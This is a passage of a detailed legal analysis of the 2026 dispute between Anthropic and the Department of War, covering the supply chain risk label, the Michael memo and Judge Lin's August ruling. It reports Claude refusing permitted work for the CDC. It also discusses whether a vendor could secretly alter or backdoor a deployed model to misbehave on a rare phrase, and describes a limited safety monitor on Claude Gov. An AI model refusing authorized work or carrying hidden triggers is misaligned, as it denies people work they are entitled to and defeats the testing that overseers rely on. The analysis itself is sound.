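The act fits most easily when the government wants more of something, or wants it sooner. Hegseth wanted Anthropic to supply a product it already sold to DoW, but on terms it had refused. The Commerce Department's rules for priority orders allow a supplier to reject a buyer who won't meet its regular terms of sale, and Anthropic could have argued that its usage policy was one of those terms. DoW could have answered that the policy covering its own use was a special one that the two sides had always negotiated. Hegseth chose the label instead, so no court had to decide, and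 it is unclear who would have won. An order under the act would have removed a contractual ban, but it could not have made Claude more reliable in a weapon, a job nobody had trained it for.

Amodei called the two threats "inherently contradictory", since one treated Anthropic as a security risk and the other treated Claude as essential to national security. They are not fully contradictory, because a buyer can badly need a product and distrust its maker, and depending on such a supplier is a real danger. But a buyer would hardly force a supplier it distrusts to keep delivering, including new models, unless it thought it could manage that danger. Section 3252 allows exclusion only when milder measures are not reasonably available, so the threat to compel Anthropic weakens the case for the label. An unnamed senior Pentagon official made this problem worse for the Pentagon by telling reporters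 that Hegseth would do both.

### Amodei's refusal

Amodei responded publicly on February 26, the day before the deadline. He listed what Anthropic had done for national security, including giving up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. He accepted that DoW, not private companies, makes military decisions, and said that Anthropic had never objected to particular operations. He explained the two restrictions, disclosed both threats and wrote that the company "cannot in good conscience accede to their request".

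In refusing, Amodei wrote that choosing contractors was DoW's prerogative but that he hoped it would reconsider. If it dropped Anthropic, he wrote, the company would help move the work to another provider without disrupting military operations. In the meantime, Claude would remain available on the terms Anthropic had proposed "for as long as required". Anthropic also said that it was not walking away from the negotiations, according to an Associated Press story by O'Brien (2026).

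If DoW's main fear was that Anthropic would cut off Claude in the middle of a war, this statement was some evidence that it wouldn't. But a company can break its promise, and a suspicious official could also have read the statement as pressure, since Amodei published it while he was still in private talks with Michael.

### The two posts of February 27

At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, Trump wrote on Truth Social, his social media platform, that he was directing every federal agency to "IMMEDIATELY CEASE" using Anthropic's technology and that the government would not do business with the company again. Agencies already using its products, such as DoW, would have six months to phase them out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic was not helpful during that period. The order, which the court called the Presidential Directive, applied only to the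 government's own use of the technology and did not mention a supply chain risk.

Hegseth posted on X at 5:14 p.m., minutes after the deadline. He directed DoW to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk and announced that, "effective immediately", no contractor, supplier or partner of the US military could conduct any commercial activity with the company. Anthropic was to continue serving DoW for up to six months. He called the decision final. This order, the Hegseth Directive, went beyond Trump's by restricting business between private companies. An airline that flew troops for the Pentagon, for example, could not have used Claude to answer its passengers' questions. Section 3252 does not give the Secretary the power to impose such a ban.

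Both men accused Anthropic of trying to "strong-arm" the department, and Hegseth wrote that its true objective was to "seize veto power" over military operations. They also attacked its politics, with Trump calling it a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and Hegseth writing of "Silicon Valley ideology" and "corporate virtue-signaling". "Strong-arm" could mean refusing the contract terms or taking the argument to the press, and much of the later litigation concerned which of these had provoked the government. When three D.C. Circuit judges declined in April to suspend the Section 4713 label, they named Anthropic's refusal to authorize the two uses as the impetus, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). The California court instead emphasized the publicity.

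Agencies began to comply that evening. GSA dropped Claude from its AI service for federal staff and canceled the deal that covered all three branches. State Department officials were told to cancel everything with Anthropic "ASAP". The Federal Housing Finance Agency, which supervises mortgage finance companies, also stopped using Claude. The military kept using the model, as both orders allowed. It used Anthropic's tools in a major air attack on Iran within hours of the posts, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report that Anthropic cites in its complaint.

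Michael and Amodei also kept negotiating. On the morning of March 4, Michael sent back a draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Hegseth had signed the formal designation the day before, and Anthropic received his letter at 8:48 p.m. on March 4. The letter was much narrower than his post. The next day, Amodei (2026) wrote in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the letter plainly covered customers only when they used Claude as a direct part of contracts with DoW, which left the vast majority of them unaffected. He wrote that Anthropic would challenge the designation in court anyway because the company did not believe it was legally sound.

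## The Pentagon memorandum that called Anthropic a risk

Hegseth did not explain how Anthropic might sabotage anything, either when he announced the label on February 27 or in the two letters, one for each statute, that reached the company on March 4. The reasons were in a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, who was still negotiating with Amodei at the time. According to Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in the D.C. Circuit, the company first saw the memo on March 19, ten days after it sued. Michael argued that Anthropic could interfere with Claude during a war, that DoW could not see inside the model, and that the company's behavior had made it impossible to trust. Government lawyers later gave up most of the claim about wartime interference and conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than other companies' models, so their case then depended on trust.

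### Four days from the post to the letters

Hegseth announced the label on a Friday. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California dated the Michael memo to the following Monday, March 2, based on DoW's index of its file, though Anthropic describes its copy as undated. On March 3, DoW's acquisition chief and its chief information officer attached the memo to a joint recommendation, and Hegseth signed the determinations. The only older document DoW offered in support of the label was a preliminary due diligence report that an outside vendor completed on February 26, two days after Hegseth first threatened Anthropic. The court found no evidence in the report of the risks that Michael described.

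Michael had been talking to Anthropic since December, so he could reasonably write an account of the talks in a day. His technical claims needed checking, and DoW did not give Anthropic a chance to comment on them. He was also assessing the company while negotiating with it. The department's rules still assigned the risk assessment to the intelligence under secretary, but Michael later declared that reorganizations in 2025 had moved AI-related risk assessments to his office.

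In the Section 3252 letter, Hegseth recited the findings that the statute requires. The exclusion took effect immediately and had no end date, though Anthropic had 30 days to appeal. In the Section 4713 notice, he imposed every kind of exclusion the statute allows on every Anthropic product it covers. He did not mention the exception for urgent cases in the notice. He had invoked it in a separate determination, in one sentence that did not describe the urgency, and Anthropic did not receive that determination until March 19.

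Michael's memo did not discuss milder measures. Hegseth's letters to Congress also left out the discussion of them that Section 3252 requires, as a government lawyer conceded at a hearing in March, according to S&P Global.

### Control over a deployed model

Michael warned that Anthropic could "disable its technology" or "alter the behavior of the model" during "ongoing warfighting operations" if it thought DoW had crossed one of its red lines. Neither Michael nor anyone else in DoW's file explained how Anthropic could technically do this. Anthropic answered with sworn declarations from its chief science officer and Thiyagu Ramasamy, its head of public sector work. The government gave the California court no evidence to contradict their account of the technology.

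By that account, Anthropic's influence over Claude Gov comes before delivery. Anthropic trained the model to work with classified material that commercial Claude may refuse to handle, and then gives it to DoW or one of DoW's main contractors. DoW and the cloud companies test it with prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its answers with those of earlier models and of people. Anthropic only responds to DoW's feedback and requests.

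After deployment, Anthropic has no remote kill switch, and its staff cannot log in to a DoW system to change or disable a running model. DoW also decides when to install a new version. Commercial Claude has safeguards that can detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov has a more limited monitor that gives prompts a risk score but cannot block an answer or affect the model, and Anthropic cannot read the scores.

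Michael's position changed as this evidence came in. In a March 17 declaration, he told the court that Anthropic's leaders were "reasonably likely" to alter or shut off Claude before or during a military operation. In his next declaration, a week later, he dropped this claim and wrote only about the risk in model updates. Government lawyers went further in the last round of briefs before the August ruling, writing that real-time access to a deployed model "is not DoW's true concern".

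He revived part of the argument in the D.C. Circuit, where he listed ways Anthropic could still affect its models after delivery and mentioned "cleared Anthropic engineers" with access to them. Anthropic replied that only DoW could grant that access and that the engineers would work under its supervision. An engineer inside a secure system could do damage, but DoW can keep such engineers out, and it faces the same danger from the staff of any contractor it lets in. Anthropic wrote in its final brief that the department had "abandoned" part of its argument, according to MLex's *US DoD pivot undermines supply chain risk designation, Anthropic says*.

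### Opaque models and the next version

Michael also wrote that DoW would have to "operate a black box controlled by a hostile party", which might contain "hidden biases or backdoors". He added that Claude could suffer from "drift" and get worse as Anthropic introduced new data.

He was wrong about drift as he described it, since a deployed Claude model stays fixed and Anthropic cannot feed it new data. Engineers use the word for a real problem, in which a fixed model does worse over time because the world no longer resembles its training data. This can happen to any company's model, however trustworthy the company is, and the customer deals with it by retesting or replacing the model.

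The black box claim is true, because a large language model consists of an enormous set of numbers that nobody can read to work out everything the model will do. James Harlow, a Justice Department lawyer, pressed this point at a hearing in California on July 30. *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War* (Parloff, 2026), a set of live notes for the law and national security website Lawfare, reports that Harlow compared Claude to a rifle, which a buyer can take apart to check that the maker built it to specification. The Department of War cannot do this with an AI model, and it has to repeat its checks with every new version. Judge Rita Lin asked whether drones were really different, since a supplier could slip self-destruct software into any shipment. Harlow answered that the models were far larger and more opaque than ordinary software.

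Opacity, though, is a reason to be careful with every AI supplier. Anthropic's lawyer, Michael Mongan, said at the hearing that all the leading AI companies have privileged access to their own models. The California court recorded the government's concession that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The government also raised Anthropic's employment of foreign nationals, and the company answered that many leading AI companies employ them.

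Harlow's remaining worry was that Anthropic might adopt a new policy and train it into the next Claude, with or without telling DoW. This is technically possible, but Anthropic said in its declarations that testing would catch such a change, and the government offered no evidence to the contrary. DoW had also audited Anthropic's existing technology for malicious changes and did not claim to have found any. Still, testers see only the answers to the prompts they try, and a developer could in principle train a model to misbehave only on a rare phrase. The government could have brought expert evidence on this weakness, which would have been a far better argument than the one about shutting Claude off in wartime, but DoW would still have needed a reason to suspect Anthropic in particular.

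The government's lawyers also took two positions that are hard to reconcile. In March they told the California court that "the challenged actions would not have occurred" if Anthropic had agreed to DoW's contract term. Later they wrote that DoW feared Anthropic might secretly alter a model to reflect its own moral judgments "regardless of DoW's contractual rights". If DoW really feared secret changes, Anthropic's signature might have been some evidence of good faith but would have given DoW little protection. As Mongan put it, a saboteur would promise anything, and the last thing he would do is take a public stand on principle.

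### The CDC refusals of 2025

The government had one real case of Claude refusing permitted work for the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). By the time of the negotiating emails, which began in December, Anthropic had told DoW that the issue was "now almost resolved".

The California court cited the negotiating emails and both of Michael's March declarations on the incident, and noted that government briefs mentioned it repeatedly. The court cited no passage of the memo about the incident. At the July hearing, Harlow left the incident out of his list of facts that justified distrust, then raised it at the end, saying he had forgotten it.

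Harlow argued that the CDC had tried to use Claude for something its contract allowed, but a restriction Anthropic had built in stopped it. He said the same could happen when the safety of troops and civilians depended on Claude. Lin objected that the agency had been using the commercial model, which had its own restrictions. Harlow answered that the incident still showed how the danger might arise.

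As Anthropic understood it, the CDC had the wrong version of the product, and the company fixed the problem when it heard of it. The court found nothing in the record to suggest that the agency thought anyone had introduced the limits maliciously or even negligently, or that it was unhappy with the fix.

The incident supports a narrower worry than sabotage, which is that Anthropic may not foresee where Claude's training will interfere with work that a contract allows. That is a good reason for DoW to test a model on its own tasks before relying on it. But a user sees a refusal at once, whereas Michael was warning about hidden changes. Anthropic also built Claude Gov partly to avoid such refusals.

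### How Michael said trust was lost

In the memo's conclusion, Michael said the risk had grown during the talks from a "potentially manageable technical and business negotiation" to an "unacceptable national security threat". He attributed this to Anthropic insisting on terms stricter than the law, asking for "an approval role in the operational decision chain", attacking DoW in the press, and questioning the use of its technology during active military operations.

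Anthropic insisted on its terms, which DoW had accepted since 2024. Michael wrote that the terms amounted to an "operational veto" and that this alone met the legal definition of a supply chain risk in Section 3252. He treated an open contract term as a form of subversion without explaining how the two were alike.

Michael later traced the "approval role" to the exceptions discussed on December 4. Anthropic denies that it ever asked for such a role and says it offered contract language expressly giving up any veto over operations. Such an offer would suggest that it did not want one.

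In his account of the question about a military operation, Michael conceded that the existing contract "clearly permitted" the use. His complaint was therefore that someone at Anthropic had asked about it. According to Parloff, Lin asked Harlow in July what the question had been, and Harlow replied that he could not discuss it in public. He did say that the executive had asked whether using Anthropic's technology in the operation was right, and that the question alarmed the contractor who heard it. Lin asked whether the executive might only have been asking if it was a good idea, and Harlow said the record ruled that out. Nobody outside the government can check this without the executive's exact words.

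Harlow thought that the question revealed a "corporate moral judgment" that Anthropic might later train into Claude. His inference requires that the executive was objecting on moral grounds, that the company shared the objection, and that it was willing to act on it in secret. DoW had evidence for at most the first of these, and Amodei's undisputed assurance to DoW that Anthropic did not object is evidence against the second.

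At the same hearing, Harlow gave other reasons for the distrust, including Michael's questions about how Anthropic protected classified details. Harlow accepted that lost trust was not enough on its own and that DoW needed "articulable facts" to explain the loss.

### The "increasingly hostile manner through the press"

Michael accused Anthropic of using the talks for public relations and of having "opted to publicly spat with DoW". He used the words "brand-building" and "marketing". He also cited "the public statements of Anthropic's CEO and others associated with the company". Anthropic complained that he never identified the statements.

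Michael had a reasonable grievance, because it is harder to reach a deal while the other side argues its case in the newspapers. But in the memo he counted only Anthropic's publicity as a sign of hostility, although both sides were arguing in public. The news coverage in DoW's file quotes Hegseth too, and Amodei complained to Michael about public statements by senior officials.

The government never withdrew this part of the memo. Its lawyers argued instead that the publicity had made no difference, because DoW "still would have assessed the same risk" if Anthropic had refused without publicity. According to Parloff, Harlow added that DoW had long known of Anthropic's public statements on AI safety and had kept working with the company, so speech could not have been the cause. He also argued that a company's speech can be evidence of its intentions.

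Michael's memo listed the press campaign among the events that turned a manageable negotiation into a national security threat, and he had no reason to include it if it added nothing to the risk. Harlow rightly notes that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years and still won DoW's business, but that does not account for the memo. The California court treated the memo's passages on the press campaign as direct evidence of retaliation, while the D.C. Circuit upheld the other label on September 25, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse.

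### The safety language in DoW's file

DoW compiled the administrative record for the California case after Anthropic sued. The record contains far more of Anthropic's safety language than Michael is known to have used. The table lists the main items.

| Item in the record | Use in the Michael memo | Later use by the government |
|---|---|---|
| Emails between Amodei and Michael, December 2025 to March 2026, in which Amodei explains how Claude behaves and fails | Michael wrote of Anthropic's hostility and its statements in the talks, without identifying them | Lawyers cited one of Michael's own emails as a sign that trust was already in doubt |
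| Amodei's essay of January 2026, 88 pages of the record | Not named; it may be among the unspecified "public statements" | Harlow spoke only generally of Anthropic's earlier statements on safety |
| Amodei's *New York Times* interview of February 12, 49 pages | Not named; it may also be among the "public statements" | None known beyond the general complaints about the press |
| News reports from January and February | Background to the complaint about the press | Lawyers cited Anthropic's disclosure of the talks as a reason for distrust |
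| A news article of March 4 on Amodei's leaked message to staff | None, since it appeared after the memo | Michael cited it on March 17, and Harlow mentioned it in July |

None of the passages that the court and Anthropic quoted from the four-page memo mentions the essay or the interview, which together fill 137 pages, so those passages don't show that Michael drew his conclusions from either one. In the essay, Amodei called for red lines and warned about "AI-enabled totalitarianism", which a suspicious official could take as a motive to resist DoW. Michael did not make this argument in any quoted passage, and Amodei's public request for limits is no evidence that he would impose them in secret.

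Michael also seems to have ignored the most technical safety language in the file, Amodei's January 15 email on how Claude behaves and fails. The email was a manufacturer's warning about its own product and bore directly on whether DoW could rely on Claude. Michael wrote about hostility when he could have used the email to argue that DoW should test Claude more strictly or keep it out of certain systems.

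Amodei sent the leaked message to his staff on February 27, hours after the Pentagon said it would cut ties with Anthropic and as his rival OpenAI was announcing its own deal. He called the "safety layer" in that deal "safety theater" and much of what OpenAI and DoW were saying "straight up lies". He thought DoW disfavored Anthropic because the company had not supported Trump, had backed AI regulation and had kept to its red lines. The message is fair evidence that he was hostile to DoW's leaders by then. But nothing in the record suggests that DoW knew of it when Hegseth signed the determination on March 3, so it does not appear to have been a reason for the label.

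Fortune (2026) reported on March 6 that Amodei had apologized for the message. He had also written that Anthropic had had productive conversations with DoW over the previous several days. Michael, who had sent Amodei the "very close" email on March 4, then posted on X that there was "no active" negotiation between the department and the company.

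## The California ruling: the label was unlawful retaliation

On March 9, the day it sued, Anthropic asked the California court to suspend the Section 3252 label and the two orders of February 27 while the case went on. Judge Rita Lin granted the request on March 26. At that stage she only had to decide whether Anthropic was likely to win, and she had little doubt that it was. If DoW was worried about the chain of command, she wrote, it "could just stop using Claude" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). She also called punishing a company for drawing public attention to the government's position in a contract dispute "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation", according to the Washington Examiner's *Judge blocks Pentagon’s punitive measures against ‘supply chain risk’ Anthropic*.

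The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Preliminary Injunction Order* (2026) barred the agencies from carrying out Trump's order and barred DoW from enforcing either Hegseth's post or the label. Anthropic had to post a $100 bond against the harm that a mistaken injunction might do. DoW could still stop using Claude or move to another provider by lawful means. Lin delayed the injunction for a week, giving the government time to seek an emergency order from a higher court, but it never did. It filed an ordinary appeal on April 2, according to Axios' *Trump administration appeals Anthropic ruling* (2026), and obeyed the injunction for the next five months.

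### Five claims, decided without a trial

Both sides then asked for summary judgment, which lets a judge decide a case without a trial when no reasonable jury could disagree about the facts that matter. In considering each side's request, the judge has to draw reasonable inferences in favor of the other side. On August 27, Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled mostly for Anthropic.

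| Claim | Result |
|---|---|
| First Amendment retaliation | Anthropic won, except against four agencies that had taken no part |
| Due process | The same |
| Hegseth's post and the Section 3252 label broke the Administrative Procedure Act | Anthropic won against Hegseth and DoW |
| Agencies imposed sanctions that no law authorized | Anthropic won against DoW and eight other agencies, and lost against the rest |
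| Trump exceeded the President's constitutional powers | Anthropic lost |

### The retaliation test

In the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals region that includes California, a plaintiff claiming retaliation must show that it engaged in constitutionally protected activity, that the government's response would "chill a person of ordinary firmness" from continuing, and that the activity was a substantial motivating factor in the response. If the plaintiff shows all this, the government must prove that it would have done the same thing without any wish to retaliate, not just that it could have.

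Government lawyers argued that Anthropic's retaliation claim failed at the outset because speech with any connection to contract negotiations is unprotected. They said Anthropic had only refused a contract term, and "no speech or expressive conduct" was at issue. Lin answered with two Supreme Court cases. In *Janus* (2018), a case about mandatory union fees for public employees, the Court held that bargaining with a state over pay and benefits can raise matters of great public concern. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the gun rights group accused a New York regulator of pressing insurers to drop it. The Court rejected the idea that official action against business relationships can never violate the First Amendment.

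The government's argument is partly right. An agency that turns down a vendor for refusing a term isn't punishing speech, even if the vendor explains its reasons publicly. Lin accepted that DoW may choose its vendors. But she counted Anthropic's private and public explanations of its red lines as protected speech, so the hard question became whether DoW had reacted to the refusal or to the publicity.

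The government did not dispute that the measures would deter an ordinary speaker. Anthropic estimated that if they stood, it would lose 50 to 100 percent of its revenue from defense contractors and other clients tied to DoW, and billions of dollars of its total 2026 revenue. Lin noted that the government had not rebutted these figures. More than a hundred business customers had contacted Anthropic in alarm, and one partner had already replaced Claude with a competing model on a non-military contract with the Food and Drug Administration. Trade associations told Lin that their members, who are government contractors, feared the same treatment, and 38 employees of major AI companies warned that professional debate would suffer.

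Lin inferred the motive from what officials had written and when they wrote it. In his post, Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "a master class in arrogance" and of "sanctimonious rhetoric". He and Trump said the company had tried to "strong-arm" the department. Lin took this to mean public pressure, because the private talks had been courteous and Amodei had offered to help DoW change vendors. She also noted that the two men had announced the punishment on social media before the formal process began, which made little sense to her unless they wanted to make a public example of Anthropic. The memo justifying the label included Michael's complaints about the press, which she treated as direct evidence of the same motive.

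The government replied that DoW would have assessed the same risk if Anthropic had refused in silence. Lin rejected this for two main reasons. First, government lawyers had also written that DoW feared secret changes to Claude whatever the contract said, so by their account signing would not have spared Anthropic the label. Second, DoW had accepted the two restrictions for two years, and its file contained no doubts about Anthropic's trustworthiness until newspapers reported the dispute.

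The timing is weaker evidence than Lin suggested. She stressed that the punishment came the day after Amodei's public refusal, but Hegseth had set the date on February 24, when he threatened to impose the label unless Anthropic signed by the 27th. His ultimatum suggests that the refusal itself mattered a great deal. Both men also complained about Anthropic's terms of service. Lin had to draw reasonable inferences in the government's favor before ruling against it without a trial, and an appeals court could decide that the question of motive needed a trial.

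However, the government had to prove that it would have acted anyway, and it had little evidence. To show that DoW had begun to doubt Anthropic before the dispute became public, the government's lawyers cited one email, but in it Michael asked Anthropic to trust DoW.

### The email of March 4

Government lawyers argued that if speech had been the problem, DoW would not have kept negotiating after Anthropic went public. Lin thought the negotiations hurt the government's case.

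On the morning of March 4, Michael emailed Amodei that he had seen the latest draft and reviewed the matter with DoW's lawyers. He thanked Amodei for being fast, said the two sides were "very close" to a deal, and appears to have attached new contract language. He hoped it would work because he was "running out of time". Michael had written the memo calling Anthropic a hostile party two days earlier, and Hegseth had signed the designation between the memo and the email.

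Lin inferred that while Michael and Amodei were working toward a contract, Hegseth and Trump were publicly punishing the company for criticizing them. She thought it plausible that DoW would have quietly reached a deal once it had made an example of the company.

More charitably, Michael may have believed that a signed contract would remove the risk, since he had blamed it partly on Anthropic's terms, and DoW could then have lifted the label. That doesn't fit the fear of secret sabotage, though, and it would mean that DoW used the label to pressure Anthropic during the negotiations. Using it that way would not be retaliation for speech, but Section 3252 does not allow it either.

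### The Pickering test

Courts use a test that is more lenient toward the government when it acts as an employer. The test comes from a case brought by Marvin Pickering, an Illinois teacher whose school board fired him over a letter to a newspaper about school spending. In 1968 the Supreme Court ruled for him after weighing his interest in speaking against the board's interest in running its schools efficiently. In 1996 the Court extended the test to independent contractors, in a case brought by a trash hauler who had criticized the commissioners of a Kansas county. An agency therefore has more freedom to react to a contractor's speech than to a private citizen's.

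Lin held that the Pickering test did not apply to Anthropic. The test covers decisions such as ending a contract or declining to award one, whereas Trump and Hegseth had barred Anthropic from every federal agency and forbidden private companies to deal with it. At the July hearing, the government's lawyer conceded that measures beyond keeping or ending a contract fall outside the test. Lin added that officials make a public example of one company to influence others, presumably AI developers and defense contractors in this case. In her view, the government was using its power over the public at large rather than managing its own suppliers.

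Lin applied the test anyway, and Anthropic won again. The government argued that the company had only objected to the terms of one contract, which was not a matter of public concern. Lin thought the company was talking about how far the government may go in using the most advanced AI.

Lin then weighed the government's interests. Its lawyers said DoW had lost trust in Anthropic because of the usage restrictions, the questions the company had asked, the refusals at the CDC and the inquiry about a military operation. They argued that a supplier DoW could not trust might interfere with its operations. Lin called this risk "undisputedly hypothetical" and found the measures far out of proportion to it. Trump's order applied to agencies with no role in national security, and Hegseth's covered business that had nothing to do with the military.

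She also thought the administration had not acted as if it believed in the danger. Hegseth had threatened to use the Defense Production Act to keep Claude, Michael had sent his email, and since April the White House had been discussing possible work with Anthropic on Mythos, a newer model. The Mythos talks are the weakest of the three as evidence of what officials believed in February, because they began after the injunction and officials could have changed their minds by then. The email is much better evidence because Michael sent it the same week as his memo.

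Lin distinguished a recent Ninth Circuit decision, American Federation of Government Employees v. Trump. That court found no retaliation in an executive order, despite hostile remarks in the talking points issued with it, because the order had a legitimate basis in national security and the government would have issued it anyway. Lin said the hostile language about Anthropic was in the orders themselves, and the government had shown no legitimate security reason for such broad bans. This comparison is the most obvious ground for an appeal. Hegseth's and Trump's posts do differ from a sheet of talking points, but DoW's narrower formal designation is closer to the executive order, and the government would have a better chance if a higher court judged the designation separately from the posts.

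At the hearing, Lin asked whether the government could end a contract solely to stop criticism of the President. The government's lawyer was "reticent to offer" a yes or no answer. Lin wrote that the argument for allowing this was already ruled out, because criticism of the government is central to what the First Amendment protects.

### No notice and no emergency

The due process claim required Anthropic to show that the government, whatever its motive, had taken away something the Fifth Amendment protects and had done so without fair procedure.

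When the government damages the reputation of a person or company, courts protect them only if they also lose a legal right, a test lawyers call "stigma-plus". In a 1971 case, the Supreme Court applied the idea to a Wisconsin law that let officials publicly post the names of excessive drinkers and barred others from selling them liquor. Nine days before Lin's ruling, the D.C. Circuit applied it to Hesai, a Chinese company that the Pentagon had listed as a "Chinese military company". Lin found that Anthropic met both parts of the test, because the government had labeled it an adversary and taken away its right to be considered for federal work.

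The government denied any real stigma, pointing to reports from April and June that Anthropic's revenue was growing. Lin gave this evidence little weight because she had suspended the measures in March. The government also argued that some agencies had not immediately complied with the orders, but she thought the instructions themselves were what mattered.

To decide how much procedure the government owed, Lin used the balancing test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), which weighs the private interest at stake, the risk of a mistake and the value of extra safeguards against it, and the government's interest in keeping its procedures as they are. The risk of a mistake was easy to show because DoW had already made one in Michael's claim about wartime interference. Lin thought Anthropic could readily have corrected that claim if DoW had asked.

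In a real emergency, officials may act first and hear objections later, for example when a suspected terrorist group could move its money before a freeze. Lin saw no comparable emergency here. DoW had tested the models it was using and controlled when any new one would be deployed, so it had time to ask Anthropic about a future model that might be dangerous before acting. Hegseth had also told Anthropic to keep serving DoW for up to six months, which supports her view.

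DoW had given Anthropic 30 days to appeal after the designation took effect, but Lin thought that was too late without an emergency. She also did not accept that the secrecy provision in Section 3252 excused DoW. The government had not shown that sensitive information had prevented it from giving Anthropic an earlier chance to respond, and it had since filed its entire record on the public docket.

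The holding is fairly narrow. Lin accepted that labels under Section 3252 will often be lawful without advance notice, either because the target is foreign and has no due process rights or because the matter is urgent. Anthropic was an American company that did a lot of business with the federal government, and nobody had shown urgency.

### What Section 3252 covers

Section 3252 requires a risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system, and Lin rejected Michael's argument that Anthropic's contract terms met this definition. She read the section as aimed at "covert acts or hacks" and saw no link between those and a position a company takes openly in negotiations. A 2010 Senate report described the danger as counterfeit or malicious code and other defects that suppliers introduce. DoW's own 2012 instructions described it as sabotage or subversion by foreign intelligence, terrorists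 or "other hostile elements".

That history does not rule out an American company being an adversary, and Lin did not need to rule it out either. She objected to the evidence. The government predicted that Anthropic, which had criticized DoW in public and asked questions about one operation, might turn to sabotage if it did not get its way. Lin found that the government had not explained how those facts supported that prediction. Many defense technology vendors could try to slip something into an update, and Anthropic differed only in having asked questions and publicly explained its refusal. If that were enough, she wrote, the Secretary could label any supplier he found too arrogant or difficult to trust, and the limits Congress set on him would mean nothing.

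She also doubted that the label was necessary, since DoW could remove Claude through its normal purchasing powers and Anthropic was willing to help.

### The ban on unrelated business

The government conceded that no statute authorized Hegseth to forbid military contractors "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Its lawyers argued that Lin should therefore assume he had not meant it. She refused, because Hegseth heads the department, wrote that the ban was effective immediately and that the decision was final, and has never withdrawn it. At the March hearing, the government's lawyer declined to agree to an injunction against the ban and said that DoW "will take action as needed".

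Lin's practical reasoning is persuasive. DoW has wide freedom to choose its contractors, so it could enforce the ban by quietly not hiring companies that kept working with Anthropic, and those companies might never learn why. Several law firms had already told clients that it might be best to reconsider their ties with Anthropic, so the post was having an effect whether or not it was valid.

### Procedural errors and pretext

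The government conceded it had made procedural errors in issuing the label but argued they were harmless. Hegseth had not discussed milder measures, and DoW had used Michael's memo instead of the risk assessment its own rules required.

An error of this kind is harmless only if it clearly had no effect on the procedure or the result. The government's lawyers wrote that there was "no doubt about the Secretary's commitment to his course of action". Lin replied that the Secretary might still have changed his mind with better information. The lawyers' argument is also odd, because Congress required officials to consider milder measures so that they would not commit to a course of action first.

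She then held that the designation was arbitrary. An agency acts arbitrarily if it ignores an important part of the problem, contradicts its own evidence or gives a reason that is not the real one. In 2019 the Supreme Court used the last of these grounds to stop the first Trump administration from adding a citizenship question to the census, finding the administration's explanation contrived.

Officials may have a preference before they review a question, and the government cited *Biden v. Texas* (2022) on this point. But in that case the agency had spent six weeks reconsidering a question it had already examined. Michael wrote his memo one business day after Hegseth ordered the label, and DoW's explanation then changed in court. Lin found that this pointed to officials deciding first and justifying the decision afterwards.

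The March 4 email was not in DoW's administrative record. Lin admitted it as further evidence of pretext under an exception for cases with signs of bad faith, but she wrote that she would have reached the same conclusion without it. The government therefore can't overturn this part of the ruling on appeal just by getting the email excluded.

### The claims that failed and the remedy

Anthropic lost its argument that Trump had no power to order every agency to stop using its technology. It had cited procurement statutes only in passing, and under a 1994 Supreme Court decision, *Dalton v. Specter*, a claim that a President exceeded a statute is not automatically a constitutional claim. Lin still ruled against the agencies that carried out the order, because it was retaliatory and came without notice. She did not rule out that a President could give such an order for a proper reason.

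The claim about unauthorized sanctions succeeded against DoW and eight other agencies: Treasury, State, Homeland Security, Energy, the General Services Administration, the Office of Personnel Management, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Federal Housing Finance Agency. Most of these agencies issued their orders within hours of Trump's post, though the government described their actions as "internal IT housekeeping". Lin found that five others, including NASA and the Department of Veterans Affairs, had taken only interim steps and made no final decision. She did not rule on Anthropic's separate argument that the government had discriminated against its viewpoint.

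The government asked Lin to send the label back to DoW for a better explanation and leave it in force in the meantime. The D.C. Circuit had done this in Hesai's case, but Lin noted that the errors there were only procedural. Here DoW had also violated the substance of Section 3252, so she canceled the label. She also granted a permanent injunction. She refused to delay it even for seven days because the government had complied since March without identifying any harm.

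In a separate order, Lin canceled the Section 3252 label, Hegseth's ban on dealings with Anthropic, and the orders that the nine agencies had issued, according to *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (Lee, Ramsden and Baptista, 2026), an analysis for the law firm Jones Walker. She kept the power to enforce compliance. DoW may still decline Anthropic's products or switch providers by lawful means, as MeriTalk, a trade publication on government technology, also reported.

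### Criticism of the ruling

The America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with the administration, published its response the next day. Thayer agreed with Lin that officials cannot end judicial review by invoking national security, but thought she had discounted what DoW must be able to demand from an AI supplier that military missions depend on. He argued that a company cannot reasonably expect to become embedded in military systems while keeping a private veto over lawful operations.

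The institute had already made a similar case to the D.C. Circuit, in what was then the only outside brief supporting the government there. It mainly argued that private companies should not dictate the terms of war, according to O'Neill (2026), in *AFPI files amicus brief supporting government authority in Anthropic case*. It also argued that a vendor able to withhold, alter or put conditions on a critical technology can create an operational risk even if it doesn't intend sabotage.

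That is a good reason for the military not to depend on such a vendor. It is a weaker objection to Lin's ruling, because Section 3252 concerns an adversary who sabotages or subverts a system, and she left DoW free to end its dependence by buying from someone else. The argument is much stronger under Section 4713, which does not mention an adversary.

Lin's answer on subcontractors is more open to criticism. DoW said that its ordinary purchasing powers would not cover the risk when Anthropic was only a subcontractor, for example if another company had built Claude into its own product. She replied that Michael had not mentioned this concern in his memo, and that procurement rules already stop contractors from giving subcontracts above $45,000 to debarred companies. But DoW had not debarred Anthropic, and the rule exempts off-the-shelf commercial items, which might include a general-purpose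 AI model. DoW could perhaps have banned Claude in each sensitive contract, although that would have been slower. Lin's point about the memo is stronger, because the law required Hegseth to consider such alternatives beforehand and nothing in the file suggests that he did.

The ruling also reflects how little evidence the government produced. A better prepared agency could supply the missing analysis and have the right official write the risk assessment, but it would still face Lin's holding that an open disagreement over contract terms is not a supply chain risk under Section 3252. Lee and colleagues are therefore only half right that the designation "failed on the record rather than on the law".

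### After the judgment
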